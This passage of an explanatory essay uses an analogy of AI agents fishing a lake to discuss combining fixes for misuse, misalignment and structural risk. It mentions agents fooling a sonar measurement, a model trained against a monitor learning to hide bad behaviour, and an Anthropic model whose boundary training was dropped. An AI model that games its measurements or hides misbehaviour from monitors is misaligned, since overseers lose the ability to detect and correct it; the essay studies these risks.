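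The case of an owner who deliberately builds an agent to empty the lake falls outside all four areas. The owner is the developer and intends the harm, so it is neither misuse nor misalignment. Nobody has made a mistake, and the risk isn't structural because changing one person's behaviour would prevent the harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas don't cover every case. Here, someone other than the developer, such as a regulator or a court, would have to act.

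### Applying several repairs at once

Shah and colleagues expect many real cases to be mixtures, and suggest applying repairs from each of the areas involved. One could reasonably object, then, that the diagnosis may hardly matter if people replace the sonar, correct the objective, train the agents to forecast, and charge for overfishing. Anthropic improved its test environments, monitoring and training without finding a single root cause. When the possible harm is serious and the repairs are easy to make, waiting for the right label would be a mistake.

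The objection is weaker when a repair for one problem can make the other worse. More skill helps an agent that overestimates how fast fish breed, but it can make an agent that fools the sonar harder to catch. Training a model to avoid being flagged by a monitor may teach it to hide bad behaviour rather than give it up, so Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor's judgements out of training.

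When developers apply several repairs at once, they also have trouble learning which one worked, and may later drop it. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of the tasks meant to teach it appropriate boundaries, and another without them. The company wasn't sure that these tasks helped, and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version without the tasks much more usable, though it also differed in other ways, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

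People can only combine the repairs within their power. The owner of one boat could install perfect sonar, reward its agent for the total catch, train it to forecast and add a shield against overfishing. If the other four boats still overfished, that owner would end up with the worst result in the fleet.
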